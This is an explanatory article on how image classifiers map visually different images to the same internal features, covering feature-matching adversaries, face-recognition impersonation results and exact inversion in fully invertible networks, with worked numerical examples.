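# Images that look like one class while a network represents them as another: feature matching and exact inversion

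## What it means for two different images to share a representation

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "goldfinch" or "hermit crab". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic steps whose constants come from training on labelled examples. At some step in the chain, two pictures that a person would put in different classes can produce the same numbers, or nearly the same. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have deliberately built such pairs to find out what information a network discards between the pixels and the label. The pairs are easy to misread because a single constructed picture can count as evidence of two opposite faults.

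### From pixels to a label

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, is a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, with three brightness values for each pixel. The first layer of a network computes many weighted sums of these numbers and usually passes each sum through a function called ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The next layer does the same to the output of the first, and so on. The list of numbers a layer outputs is the network's *representation* of the image at that layer, and each number in the list is a *feature*. The last layer outputs one score per class, called a *logit*. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the class with the highest score is the predicted label.

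*Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014) studies a typical early network. Its later layers hold 4,096 numbers each, and it ends in 1,000 logits, one for each class in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) use "representation" more narrowly, only for the layer just before the logits, so what follows it is a linear classifier.

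The correct label has to come from outside this arithmetic, from what the literature calls the *oracle*. For photographs the oracle is a person or, in practice, several people who may disagree. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) accepted a new label for an altered image only when more than 70% of their raters agreed on it. Their definition of the oracle includes a "garbage class" for inputs that nobody could label. In artificial problems the oracle can be a formula. One standard test problem consists of points on two concentric spheres, where a point's distance from the centre determines its true class.

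### Three sets of matching inputs

Which other inputs a network fails to distinguish from a reference image x depends on where in the network one looks. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) defines three *pre-images*, each a set of inputs x′. Here Fᵢ is the network up to layer i, F is the map from pixels to logits, and D is the map from pixels to predicted label.

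- The layer pre-image contains every x′ with Fᵢ(x′) = Fᵢ(x).
- The logit pre-image contains every x′ with F(x′) = F(x).
- The label pre-image contains every x′ with D(x′) = D(x).

Each set lies inside the next, because everything after layer i uses only the output of layer i. If two images have the same output at layer i, they also have the same logits and therefore the same label. But two images can share a label with different logits, since (5, 1) and (2, 1) both pick the first class. They can also differ before a ReLU and match after it, since ReLU sends both −3 and −1 to zero. A match at an early layer is therefore a much stronger finding than a match on the label.

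Two images that match at one layer of a network also match at every later layer, provided the match is exact and covers every branch that carries data forward. Many networks have connections that carry data around a layer, so images that match on one branch can still differ on the other. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, therefore matched images only at points where all branches converge. A search that matches a layer only approximately leaves a small difference, which later layers may enlarge, so the match needs a separate check further on. Feather and colleagues required that the network also give both images the same label.

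### Why collisions are certain

Matching the logits of a reference image means satisfying 1,000 equations with 150,528 unknowns. The Jacobian of F is the table of how fast each logit changes with each pixel value. Near a solution where F is smooth and its Jacobian has full rank (1,000), the solutions form a surface of 150,528 − 1,000 = 149,528 dimensions. This is the number of independent directions in which one can start to move from that solution without changing any logit.

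Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues (2018) explain in *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks* that a network made of linear layers and ReLUs divides the space of inputs into polytopes and computes a linear formula, Ax + b, inside each one. An image can move in any direction in the null space of A without changing its representation, until it reaches the edge of its polytope. The count of these free directions is therefore exact throughout each polytope.

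Some different images must still share the same logits when pixel values and logits are rounded. With 256 levels for each of the 150,528 pixel values, there are 2 to the power 1,204,224 possible images, while 1,000 logits stored at 32 bits each can take at most 2 to the power 32,000 combinations.

A ReLU layer can map different inputs to the same output even when it has more outputs than inputs. Xie (2026), in *The Injectivity Threshold of a Gaussian ReLU Layer*, proved that a large layer with random Gaussian weights and no bias keeps all inputs distinct only above a sharp threshold in the ratio of outputs to inputs. The threshold lies between 4 and 7, and numerical work puts it near 6.7. About half the neurons output zero at any given input, and even the input direction with the fewest active neurons must have at least as many of them as the layer has inputs. A layer designed to keep inputs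 distinct needs only twice as many outputs as inputs, so the threshold for trained weights may differ from the one for random weights.

Behrmann and colleagues studied layers trained on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. In a network with 3,500 first-layer neurons, a test image that activated enough of them to supply 784 independent equations had a first-layer representation that no other input shared. In a network with only 100 first-layer neurons, they constructed a "6" and a "4" whose first-layer features were identical to those of a real "3".

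A collision is not always a fault. Recognising an object requires discarding its pose and the direction of the light, so a network that merged only such variants would be working correctly. The dimension count gives the size of a pre-image but not its contents, so it is consistent with all 149,528 directions being harmless changes of background texture. A collision is a fault when the pre-image contains images from more than one true class.

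Jacobsen and colleagues call an input x′ an *invariance-based adversarial example* if G(x′) = G(x) but o(x′) ≠ o(x), where o is the oracle and G may be a layer, the logits or the label. A follow-up, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), gives the simple example of a digit classifier that first turns every pixel black or white at a threshold of 0.5. Strokes on the same side of the threshold as the background vanish, and two images that a person reads as a "1" and a "4" become identical before the network computes anything.

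Tramèr and colleagues object that the definition is too broad when G is only the label. Given a picture of an 8, any ordinary digit that the classifier mistakes for an 8 would qualify, so every test error becomes an adversarial example. They therefore add the requirements that x′ lie within a fixed distance of x and that people assign it a definite class other than "garbage". The objection is sound for labels but much weaker for a match on all the logits or on a hidden layer, because there is no reason to expect a misclassified digit to reproduce the whole list of scores. The requirement of a definite class is worth keeping in every case, because matching x with an image that looks like static is a different finding from matching it with one that looks like a different animal.

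### A two-pixel example

Suppose images have two pixels, with brightness x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, and a network computes a single feature, 10·x₁. People classify these images by x₂ alone, as dark below 0.5 and light above. The constructed image must have the same feature as one image, the *reference image*, and should look to a person like another, the *appearance image*.

| Image | x₁ | x₂ | Feature | Class according to a person |
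|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance image | 0.50 | 0.10 | 5.0 | dark |
| Reference image | 0.55 | 0.90 | 5.5 | light |
| Constructed image | 0.55 | 0.10 | 5.5 | dark |

The constructed image differs from the reference image by 0.80 in the one pixel that decides the true class, yet the two have the same feature value. It differs from the appearance image by 0.05 in a pixel that no person uses. That change is too small to see, but it raises the feature from 5.0 to 5.5.

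One image can thus show that the network is both too insensitive to a change that matters and too sensitive to a change that does not. Which fault an observer reports depends on the image chosen as the starting point. Jacobsen and colleagues make the same point about labels, writing that the "key difference is the change of reference". A misclassified input has the same true class as a correctly classified image of its own class, but a different prediction. If it is instead compared with a correctly classified image of the predicted class, the prediction is the same and the true class differs.

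In the 2019 follow-up, Jacobsen and colleagues considered a classifier that separates points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3 in 500 dimensions. It measures distance from the centre but leaves out ten of the coordinates, and it is right on nearly 100% of ordinary test points. Moving a point along the outer sphere until much of its length lies in the ten missing coordinates changes the prediction to "inner", though the point's true class is still "outer". Moving a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by increasing only the missing coordinates changes its true class but not the prediction. In both cases, the classifier assigns a point on the outer sphere to the inner one.

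The two faults are still separate properties of a network. For a linear map, as the same authors note, the largest singular value limits how far a small change can move the output, while the null space contains the changes that have no effect, and neither determines the other. Reducing the weight in the two-pixel network from 10 to 1 makes the feature ten times less responsive, but x₂ still has no effect and the constructed image still matches the reference's feature value exactly. If the reference image is instead moved to (0.95, 0.90), the constructed image becomes (0.95, 0.10), which differs visibly from the appearance image even though the feature still doesn't depend on x₂.

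Two images can share a feature even when the network responds to the pixel people care about, x₂. Suppose the feature is instead 10·x₁ + x₂, which gives the reference image a feature of 5.5 + 0.9 = 6.4. An image with x₁ = 0.63 and x₂ = 0.10 also has a feature of 6.4, although it looks dark and the reference looks light. The rise of 0.08 in x₁, multiplied by 10, cancels the fall of 0.80 in x₂. The match shows only that the two changes together leave the feature unchanged. Testing whether x₂ has an effect of its own requires changing x₂ alone.

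### Reconstructing images from their features

With two pixels one can read the solution off the formula. In a real network the usual approach is to search for it, and the method comes largely from work with a different aim, that of reconstructing a picture from its features to see what they preserve. Mahendran and Vedaldi start from random noise and look for the image x that minimises

‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + penalty(x),

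where Φ is the network up to the chosen layer and Φ₀ the representation of the reference image. The first term measures how far the match is from perfect. The penalty keeps pixel values in a normal range and discourages abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels. Backpropagation, the procedure that ordinarily computes how to adjust a network's weights, here computes how to adjust each pixel while the weights stay fixed. The search repeats the adjustment for hundreds of steps, reducing the step size as it goes.

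Over 100 ImageNet photographs, the remaining error at the logits averaged 8.5% of the typical distance between the logits of two photographs. From one reference image, the method produced five visibly different reconstructions with practically the same logits. Reconstructions of a flamingo from the deepest layers contained several copies of the bird or its parts at various positions and sizes. With a much weaker penalty, the match remained very accurate, but the results barely resembled natural images. The reconstruction therefore depends on the penalty as well as on the network, and a handful of reconstructions is a sample from a very large pre-image, biased towards images with a low penalty.

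The idea predates 2014. Mahendran and Vedaldi cite similar algorithms for small neural networks from 1986 and 1989, and a 2011 study that gave any two images nearly identical SIFT features, which are hand-designed, by adding a little structured noise. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015) describes a faster alternative, which is to train a second network to produce the image from the features. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) point out a drawback of this method for studying pre-images in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*. When many images fit the same features, the second network may return something like their average.

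The same kind of search can produce pairs from different classes if it starts from a photograph of another class and has to stay close to that photograph. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) constructed such images, called *feature adversaries*, in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, and also drew on earlier searches for tiny changes that alter a label. With a fully invertible network, whose final layer has as many numbers as the input, no search is needed because one can compute the image directly from those numbers.

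## Matching hidden features in ordinary networks by gradient descent

Sabour and colleagues start from two photographs of different classes, say a car as the appearance image and a dog as the reference image. They adjust the pixels of the car until a hidden layer of the network outputs nearly the same numbers as it does for the dog, while the picture still looks like the car. In symbols, they look for the image I that minimises

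‖φₖ(I) − φₖ(I_ref)‖² subject to ‖I − I_app‖∞ < δ,

where φₖ is the network up to layer k, I_ref is the reference image and I_app is the appearance image. The expression ‖·‖∞ stands for the largest change in any single pixel value. With δ = 10 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a pixel value of 100 may end up anywhere between 90 and 110. Sabour and colleagues used that limit for most images and networks and raised it only for layers close to the input. They concede that the largest change is not the best measure of what people can see. As they raised δ the distortion became visible, but it showed little or no trace of the reference image.

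The optimiser is L-BFGS-B. Plain gradient descent uses only the slope of the objective at the current point, whereas L-BFGS also estimates the curvature from recent gradients and so chooses better steps. The final "B" stands for bounds, which here keep each pixel within δ of its original value.

The method extends an attack by Szegedy and colleagues (2014), who searched for the smallest change to an image that makes a network output a chosen wrong label. Sabour and colleagues replaced the label with the hidden features of a second image.

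### How close the match comes

Most of the experiments use CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier with 227 × 227 × 3 = 154,587 input values. The main target is FC7, the last hidden layer before the class scores, which holds 4,096 numbers. Other runs target P5, a pooling layer with 9,216 numbers, and C3, a convolutional layer with 64,896.

The objective contains no label, but networks almost always give the constructed image the reference's label. For 100 random pairs matched at FC7 with δ = 10, CaffeNet did so in 95% of cases. In the other 5%, it gave a label that matched neither the reference nor the appearance image. Five other networks, two of them trained partly or wholly on photographs of places, gave the reference's label in 97% to 100% of cases.

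To measure the remaining difference, Sabour and colleagues divide the feature distance between the constructed image and the reference by the distance between the appearance image and the reference. A ratio of 1 means no progress, and 0 means an exact match. At FC7, the average ratio was 0.32 with δ = 5, 0.12 with δ = 10 and 0.05 with δ = 25. In a larger set of more than 20,000 pairs, only 0.1% stayed above 0.8, even at δ = 5. The constructed images also moved far from their appearance images in feature space. At δ = 10, only 8% were closer to their own appearance image than two images of that class typically are to each other.

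Lower layers are harder to match. At Conv2, the second convolutional layer, the ratio was still 0.66 at δ = 10 and 0.45 at δ = 25.

Mahendran and Vedaldi's method of reconstructing pictures from features shows where in the network the change happens. For a constructed image, reconstructions from the low layers resemble the appearance image, while those from FC7 resemble the reference. So the small perturbation grows as it passes through the network until it dominates the representation.

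The match is specific to the network used in the search. On average, other networks misclassified 54% of the constructed images, but usually as a class other than the reference's. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), on attacks against models that screen images for unsafe content, criticises feature matching on similar grounds, arguing that a perturbation fitted to one target image captures that image's peculiarities rather than the general concept the attacker wants to imitate.

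### Are the copied features typical of natural images?

A point can be close to the reference and still be odd, for instance because it lies in a direction where no real photographs do. Sabour and colleagues ran two kinds of test for this.

One test compares the nearest neighbours of the constructed image and the reference, meaning the training images with the closest features. The researchers found the three nearest neighbours of each, leaving out the reference itself. On CaffeNet, the two sets were identical for 71% of pairs and shared at least two images for 95%. On GoogLeNet, a deeper network, the figures were 87% and 100%. The researchers also ranked every image in a class by its average distance to its three nearest neighbours, a rough measure of how crowded its surroundings are. On CaffeNet, the constructed image and the reference differed in rank by about 6% of the class in the median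 case and 65% in the worst case.

The other test estimates local density by fitting a Gaussian distribution to the features of 15 images picked at random from the reference's 20 nearest neighbours. The fit uses probabilistic principal component analysis, which finds the few directions in which the points vary most. The test then moves the centre of the Gaussian to the reference and computes how probable the constructed image is under this distribution. The five close neighbours left out of the fit, and the 41st to 50th nearest, serve as comparisons. The constructed images fitted the distribution well. A further check, which does not assume a Gaussian, compared the directions from the constructed image to the 15 neighbours with the directions from the reference to them, and gave the same answer. Results were similar whether the reference came from the training or the validation photographs,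 so they do not depend on the network having been trained on the reference.

These tests are easy to pass at FC7. The Gaussian peaks at the reference, so any point close enough to the reference scores well, however it was produced, and the search often brings the constructed image closer than any natural image. Closeness also leads to shared neighbours. The results at P5 are stronger evidence because the match there is looser. Images can also fail these tests. The Gaussian described the results less well when Sabour and colleagues replaced the full search with a single gradient step, which doesn't get as close to the reference.

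An image with typical features can still respond atypically to noise. *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?* (2025) applies feature matching to medical images and to vision transformers, a newer type of network. The matched images were much more sensitive to random noise than the originals. Adding noise and checking whether the predicted label changed was enough to detect many of them. Mild noise can change the label of a constructed image whose features match a dog's, even though it leaves the label of a natural dog photograph unchanged.

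### How label attacks differ

An attack that aims only at a wrong label preserves more of the original representation. Sabour and colleagues counted the neurons that were active (had non-zero output) for both the appearance image and the attacked image, and divided by the number active for at least one of them.

| Layer | Active neurons shared after feature matching | Active neurons shared after a label attack |
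|---|---|---|
| C1 | 78% | 94% |
| C3 | 60% | 85% |
| C5 | 33% | 70% |
| FC7 | 12% | 39% |

The total number of active neurons in the convolutional layers (C1 to C5) hardly changed, so feature matching switched many neurons off and about as many others on. The label attacks also failed the density test. Sabour and colleagues fitted a Gaussian around the nearest natural neighbour of a label-attacked image, and the Gaussian described the attacked image poorly.

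Part of this contrast may come from the size of the perturbation. The label attack looks for the smallest change that produces the wrong label, so it stops soon after crossing the class boundary. Feature matching continues as long as it can bring the image's features closer to the target's within δ. An image from a label attack that used all of δ might share fewer active neurons with the original, so the comparison does not separate the effect of a larger perturbation from that of a different objective.

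### A linear explanation that falls short

Goodfellow and colleagues (2014) had attributed label attacks to networks being too linear. In a weighted sum over 150,000 inputs, tiny changes to each input add up to a large change in the total if every change has the same sign as its weight. If that also explains feature adversaries, a linear approximation of the network should be enough to find them.

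Sabour and colleagues tested this by replacing the network with its tangent at the appearance image,

φ(I) ≈ φ(I_app) + J·(I − I_app),

where J is the Jacobian of the features. They solved the same problem with the same pixel limit in this linear model, then gave the resulting image to the real network. At FC7 the distance ratio never fell below 0.8, whereas the ordinary search reaches 0.12 at δ = 10. Raising δ did not reliably help either, because the real network departs further from its tangent as the image moves.

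The result rules out a single linear approximation for the whole search, but the network could still be nearly linear over short distances, since the successful search recomputes the gradient at each of up to several hundred steps and may follow a new tangent each time. Later theory makes short-range linearity plausible, at least for networks with random weights. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proves that one step is enough to flip the sign of such a network's single output. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) shows that small adversarial perturbations also exist for deeper networks and explains that these networks are close to linear at that scale. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) proves the single-step result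 for random convolutional networks of constant depth.

These theorems concern flipping the sign of one output, which is a much easier task than feature matching. It takes a perturbation of roughly ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the length of the image as a vector and d is the number of values in it. For CaffeNet's input size, √d is about 393, so the change is about 0.25% of the image's length, ignoring constants. Feature matching has to bring 4,096 numbers close to chosen values. If a picture's pixel values are around 120, a change of 10 in each is about 8% of its length, or some thirty times as much. A network that is close to linear over the smaller change can easily be far from linear over the larger one.

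The same scaling suggests one reason the method struggled with small images. On LeNet, a small digit classifier, Sabour and colleagues succeeded with some handwritten digits from MNIST and some images from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs. For others, they had to raise δ until traces of the reference became visible. An MNIST digit has only 784 pixels, so √d is 28 and the sign-flipping perturbation is about 3.6% of the image's length, fourteen times the percentage for a CaffeNet input.

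The search also failed on full-sized images, so input size cannot be the whole explanation. In a version of CaffeNet further trained to recognise photographic styles, Sabour and colleagues could easily match the class scores, but the search at FC7 often ended far from the reference. They suspect that the extra training distorted the features, so that the Euclidean distance between them was no longer a useful measure. The choice of layer also matters, because images with matching class scores can still have clearly different hidden features.

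### Networks that have learned nothing

The results from untrained networks most limit what a match can prove. Sabour and colleagues repeated the search on CaffeNet with random weights. In one version they drew the weights from the distribution normally used to initialize training. In the other they made the random weights orthogonal, which stops a layer from stretching some directions of its input much more than others. The table gives the average distance ratio.

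| δ | FC7, trained | FC7, random | FC7, orthogonal random | Conv2, trained | Conv2, random | Conv2, orthogonal random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 15 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

Gradient descent can match FC7 features at δ = 10 as closely in a network with orthogonal random weights as in the trained one. Plain random weights leave a ratio of 0.26, but that gap also disappears by δ = 25. A random network has never received a label, so it cannot have learned to ignore the difference between a car and a dog. A successful match therefore does not necessarily reveal anything that training discarded. Every network that turns 154,587 numbers into 4,096 has collisions. The experiment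 also shows that near-collisions with a chosen photograph lie within a barely visible distance of nearly any other photograph, even in an untrained network.

Sabour and colleagues conclude only that the structure of the network "may be one significant factor". Layer size alone does not predict how close the search gets to the reference. In the trained network, it got closer at Conv3 than at Norm2, although Conv3 has 50% more values. Training did make Conv2 easier to manipulate. At δ = 10, the trained network reaches 0.66 at that layer, compared with 0.78 and 0.81 for the two random versions. At FC7, whether training seems to have any effect depends on which kind of random network is used for comparison. Separating the effect of training from that of the architecture therefore requires results from an untrained network as well.

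### Searches without a pixel limit

*LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (Rozsa, Günther and Boult, 2016) replaced L-BFGS with a simpler loop. LOTS (layerwise origin-target synthesis) computes the gradient of half the squared feature distance and scales it so that the largest pixel change is 1. It subtracts the result from the image, clips pixel values to between 0 and 255, and repeats. It keeps fractional pixel values between steps but tests a rounded image, which could be stored as an ordinary picture file. The target can be any list of numbers, including the average features of many photographs. The loop stops when the features are close enough to the target or the network outputs the desired label.

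Rozsa and colleagues applied LOTS to face recognition, where feature matching is a practical threat. Instead of outputting a label, many face recognition systems compare the features of a new photograph with a stored average for each person and accept the photograph if the distance is below a threshold. By design, they accept any image with the right features. Rozsa and colleagues set the threshold so that one in a thousand comparisons between different people would pass by accident. They then tried to make single photographs of twelve celebrities pass as each of about 2,620 people that the VGG Face network recognizes. Within 500 steps, the attack succeeded for every target when the system compared features, and for about 98% of targets when the network itself had to output the person's label. The attacks on feature comparison also made less visible changes. However, the required match is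 looser than the one at FC7 in CaffeNet, since the image only has to be about as close to a person's stored average as the system requires of a genuine photograph.

Jacobsen and colleagues used gradient descent to match the whole list of class scores. For a ResNet-152, a 152-layer network trained on ImageNet, they minimised the mean squared error

(1/1000) · Σⱼ (Fⱼ(x) − Fⱼ(x_ref))²,

where Fⱼ is the logit of class j and the sum runs over all 1,000 classes. They ran 3,000 steps of Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each pixel from its recent gradients, with a learning rate of 0.01 and no limit on how far a pixel could move. Their appendix calls the network a "ResNet-154", presumably a slip.

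An attack on the label only has to make one logit larger than the other 999. Matching all 1,000 logits also copies the network's confidence and its ranking of the other classes, so a system that rejects uncertain predictions would treat the constructed image like the reference. The search reduces the difference between the two images' logits without bringing it exactly to zero, so it approximates the logit pre-image. Jacobsen and colleagues regard feature adversaries as equivalent to this approximate form of their attack.

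### Is it just a targeted attack seen from the other image?

Jacobsen and colleagues count the matched pair as evidence of excessive invariance, because the picture has changed from a dog to a car while the network's output has stayed the same. A sceptic can describe the same computation as an attack, in which a slight change to a photograph of a car makes the network treat it as a dog. Surveys also treat it as an attack. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), for example, presents the method of Sabour and colleagues as a version of the L-BFGS label attack that needs a target image and a layer instead of a target label. Both descriptions are true of the same image, as in the two-pixel example, so the disagreement is over which fault in the network made the match possible.

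Tramèr and colleagues add a distance limit to the definition, and under that limit the sceptic is right about how to classify the constructed car. It is within 10 levels per pixel of the original car, so it is a sensitivity-based adversarial example for the car. It is about as far from the dog as any photograph of a car is, so it is an invariance-based example for the dog only if the limit is large enough to allow changing one photograph into an unrelated one.

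Another reason to doubt the invariance reading, independent of definitions, is that the unaltered car and the dog have very different features, so the network responds to the difference between them. The perturbation cancels that response, just as a small change in x₁ could cancel a large one in x₂ in the two-pixel example. The search therefore shows only that a small perturbation can undo the effect of nearly any change of content on the features. It does not show that the prediction is stable between the two images, because confidence can drop along the straight line between them.

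Feature matching is much harder in a network that is less sensitive to small perturbations, as expected if cancellation by such perturbations makes the match possible. Engstrom and colleagues matched representations in two kinds of ResNet-50, one trained in the ordinary way and one adversarially trained, meaning trained on worst-case small perturbations of its inputs. In the ordinary network, the search came close to the reference's representation with a small change that left the image looking nearly identical to the starting image. In the adversarially trained network, it came close only when the permitted change was much larger than the perturbations used in training. Even when the permitted change was small and the match poor, the image began to show recognisable features of the reference. Feature matching therefore seems to be easy in ordinary networks mostly because they are oversensitive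 to small perturbations.

Engstrom and colleagues suggested that, for adversarially trained networks, two images may have to look alike to have similar representations. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) found exceptions in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*. They matched representations starting from noise and added a term to the objective that rewards visual difference from the reference, measured with LPIPS, a distance computed from the early layers of another network and tuned to human judgements of similarity. With this term, even adversarially trained networks gave matches that looked nothing like the reference. The resemblance in the earlier experiments therefore came partly from the search, which stops at the first match it reaches even though the pre-image contains others. It is hard to attribute this finding to tiny perturbations, because the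 search does not require the image to keep looking like a particular photograph. But an image that does not look like a dog may not look like any other class either, in which case it is not an invariance-based adversarial example as Tramèr and colleagues define it.

Under either reading, fixing feature adversaries requires changing how the earlier layers compute the representation. Retraining only the end of the network is unlikely to help, because the layers after a close match have little information left to tell the two images apart. *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?* cites earlier work in which adjusting the final linear layer failed to solve the problem.

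Changing an image's content directly and checking that the prediction stays the same can give evidence of invariance that oversensitivity cannot explain. Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST digits towards a different digit without consulting any network. They then tested a classifier proven to keep its correct prediction on 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier agreed with human raters on 60% of digits altered by an automatic procedure within that limit, and on 12% of digits altered by hand, which is no better than chance. The proof covers every change within the limit, including those that turn a 3 into a 5, so a hidden cancelling perturbation cannot explain the unchanged predictions.

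## Swapping the ignored variables in a fully invertible network

A gradient search leaves some difference between the two images' features, and when that difference is large, the search can't show whether a closer match exists. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues avoided both problems by building a classifier that can run backwards. For any final-layer output, even one combined from two images, the network can compute the one input that produces it. They combined the class scores of one image with the remaining final-layer outputs of another, then ran the network backwards to see the resulting image.

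### Layers that can be undone

Their classifier is a modified version of a network that Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018) introduced in *i-RevNet*. Its building block, the *coupling layer*, splits its input into two halves, x₁ and x₂, and computes

y₁ = x₁, y₂ = x₂ + t(x₁),

where t is a small ordinary network. The inverse is

x₁ = y₁, x₂ = y₂ − t(y₁).

The inverse computes t forward and subtracts the result, so t need not be invertible. In i-RevNet, t consists of three convolutions, each preceded by a ReLU, and the middle one has a quarter as many channels as the other two. t loses much of the information about x₁, but the layer loses none because it also passes x₁ on unchanged. The next layer swaps the roles of the halves, so both change over the depth of the network. Feistel ciphers, a family of encryption schemes, use the same method.

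Networks usually also shrink the image, which reduces computation and lets values in later layers depend on a larger area of the image. Max-pooling, for example, keeps the largest of four neighbouring values and discards the other three. i-RevNet instead moves the four values into four separate channels at one position. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels with 3 channels first becomes a grid of 112 × 112 with 12 channels, and after four more such steps a grid of 7 × 7 with 3,072 channels. Both grids contain 150,528 numbers, as many as the photograph.

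i-RevNet is invertible except for its last stage, which averages each channel over the 49 grid positions, applies a ReLU and computes the 1,000 class scores as weighted sums of the results. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues removed this stage and used 1,000 of the network's 150,528 outputs directly as the class scores. They call these 1,000 outputs the *logit variables*, z_s, and the other 149,528 the *nuisance variables*, z_n. The predicted label depends only on z_s.

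Removing the projection also removes the averaging that let the class scores draw on the whole picture. A discrete cosine transform, also used in JPEG compression, replaces it. The transform expresses a grid of numbers as a sum of wave patterns, from uniform to very finely rippled, and returns the strength of each. The strength of the uniform pattern is the grid's average times a constant. The class scores come from the low-frequency components, so they draw on much the same information as the averages provided. The higher frequencies keep what averaging would have lost, and the inverse transform recovers the original grid.

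The fully invertible network is a respectable classifier by the standards of its time, though clearly less accurate than the better ones. On ImageNet, it gives the wrong top label for 29.50% of test photographs, compared with 30.43% for ResNet-18 and 24.70% for ResNet-50, two standard networks of 18 and 50 layers. The i-RevNet that keeps the number of values constant but still ends in a projection has an error of 26.7%.

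### The swap, first with two numbers

Take a single coupling layer with one number in each half and t(x₁) = x₁². Let y₂ be the logit and y₁ the nuisance variable:

y₁ = x₁, y₂ = x₂ + x₁².

The reference image (1, 2) gives the output (1, 3), and the appearance image (3, 1) gives (3, 10). Combining the appearance image's nuisance value, 3, with the reference's logit, also 3, gives (3, 3), which inverts to x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 3 − 3² = −6.

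| Image | x₁ | x₂ | Nuisance variable y₁ | Logit y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Appearance | 3 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Constructed | 3 | −6 | 3 | 3 |

The construction for photographs is the same:

x_met = F⁻¹(z_s of the reference image, z_n of the appearance image).

Swapping the variables takes one forward pass for each photograph and one inverse pass for the combination. There is no optimisation, so there is no step size to tune, no penalty that favours some solutions and no risk of getting stuck. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues call the procedure *metameric sampling*, after the metamers of colour science, lights of different composition that look the same to a person. The constructed image is a logit metamer of the reference.

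They applied it to MNIST digits and ImageNet photographs and printed each result with the reference at the top, the constructed image in the middle and the appearance image at the bottom. The middle image looks like the bottom one but has all the logits of the top one, 10 on MNIST and 1,000 on ImageNet. They conclude that one can change the class-specific content of almost any image without changing the "hidden activations". In the fully invertible network, that phrase can only refer to the logits, because the pre-image of any layer's full output is a single image. Different images can collide only because the logits are just part of the final output.

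The construction also describes the logit pre-image much better than a search can. For an ordinary network, the count of 149,528 free dimensions describes the pre-image only near a solution. In the fully invertible network, the choices of z_n correspond one-to-one with the members of the pre-image, which is therefore a single connected piece. In the two-number example, it is the curve x₂ = 3 − x₁². The logit is 3 everywhere on this curve, including at (1, 2), (2, −1) and (3, −6).

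One doubt about feature adversaries was that the prediction might change between the reference and the constructed image. In the fully invertible network, gradually changing the ignored variables z_n from the reference's values to the appearance image's, and inverting at every step, gives a continuous path of inputs. The logits are constant along this path, so the prediction does not change. The path curves through pixel space, and the inputs along it may not be sensible pictures.

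### How much of the result follows from counting

The word "ignored" can mislead because the network uses x₁ to compute y₂, even though the label does not depend on y₁ once y₂ is known. Changing only x₁ in the reference image, from 1 to 3, raises the logit from 3 to 11. The swap brings the logit back to 3 by also lowering x₂ from 2 to −6. The same kind of cancellation makes feature adversaries hard to interpret. It shows that "nuisance variable" describes a number in the final layer, not the part of the image that number resembles.

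The constructed image differs from the appearance image in only 1,000 of 150,528 final-layer numbers, or 0.7%. It will therefore probably look like the appearance image, unless the inverse greatly enlarges that difference.

For comparison, let F be an untrained network that applies a random rotation to the 150,528-dimensional space of images, and call any 1,000 of the rotated coordinates "logits". A rotation preserves lengths, so replacing the appearance image's logits with the reference's changes the image, on average, by about √(1,000/150,528), or 8%, of its distance from the reference. If the two photographs typically differ by 80 brightness levels per pixel value, the swap adds noise of about 6.5 levels, which is less than the 10 levels that Sabour and colleagues allowed. The constructed image would look like the appearance image with faint noise, but its logits would match the reference's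 exactly.

So the observation that z_n determines what the picture shows is not enough alone to reveal anything that training did. The trained network differs in that its 1,000 logits classify about 70% of photographs correctly. A classifier that was right about every input could not give x_met the reference's logits while people saw the appearance image's class, so the swaps prove that the trained network is wrong about these inputs. The error could be due to insensitivity to the content or oversensitivity to some small pattern, depending on how far x_met is from the appearance image in pixels, as with feature adversaries.

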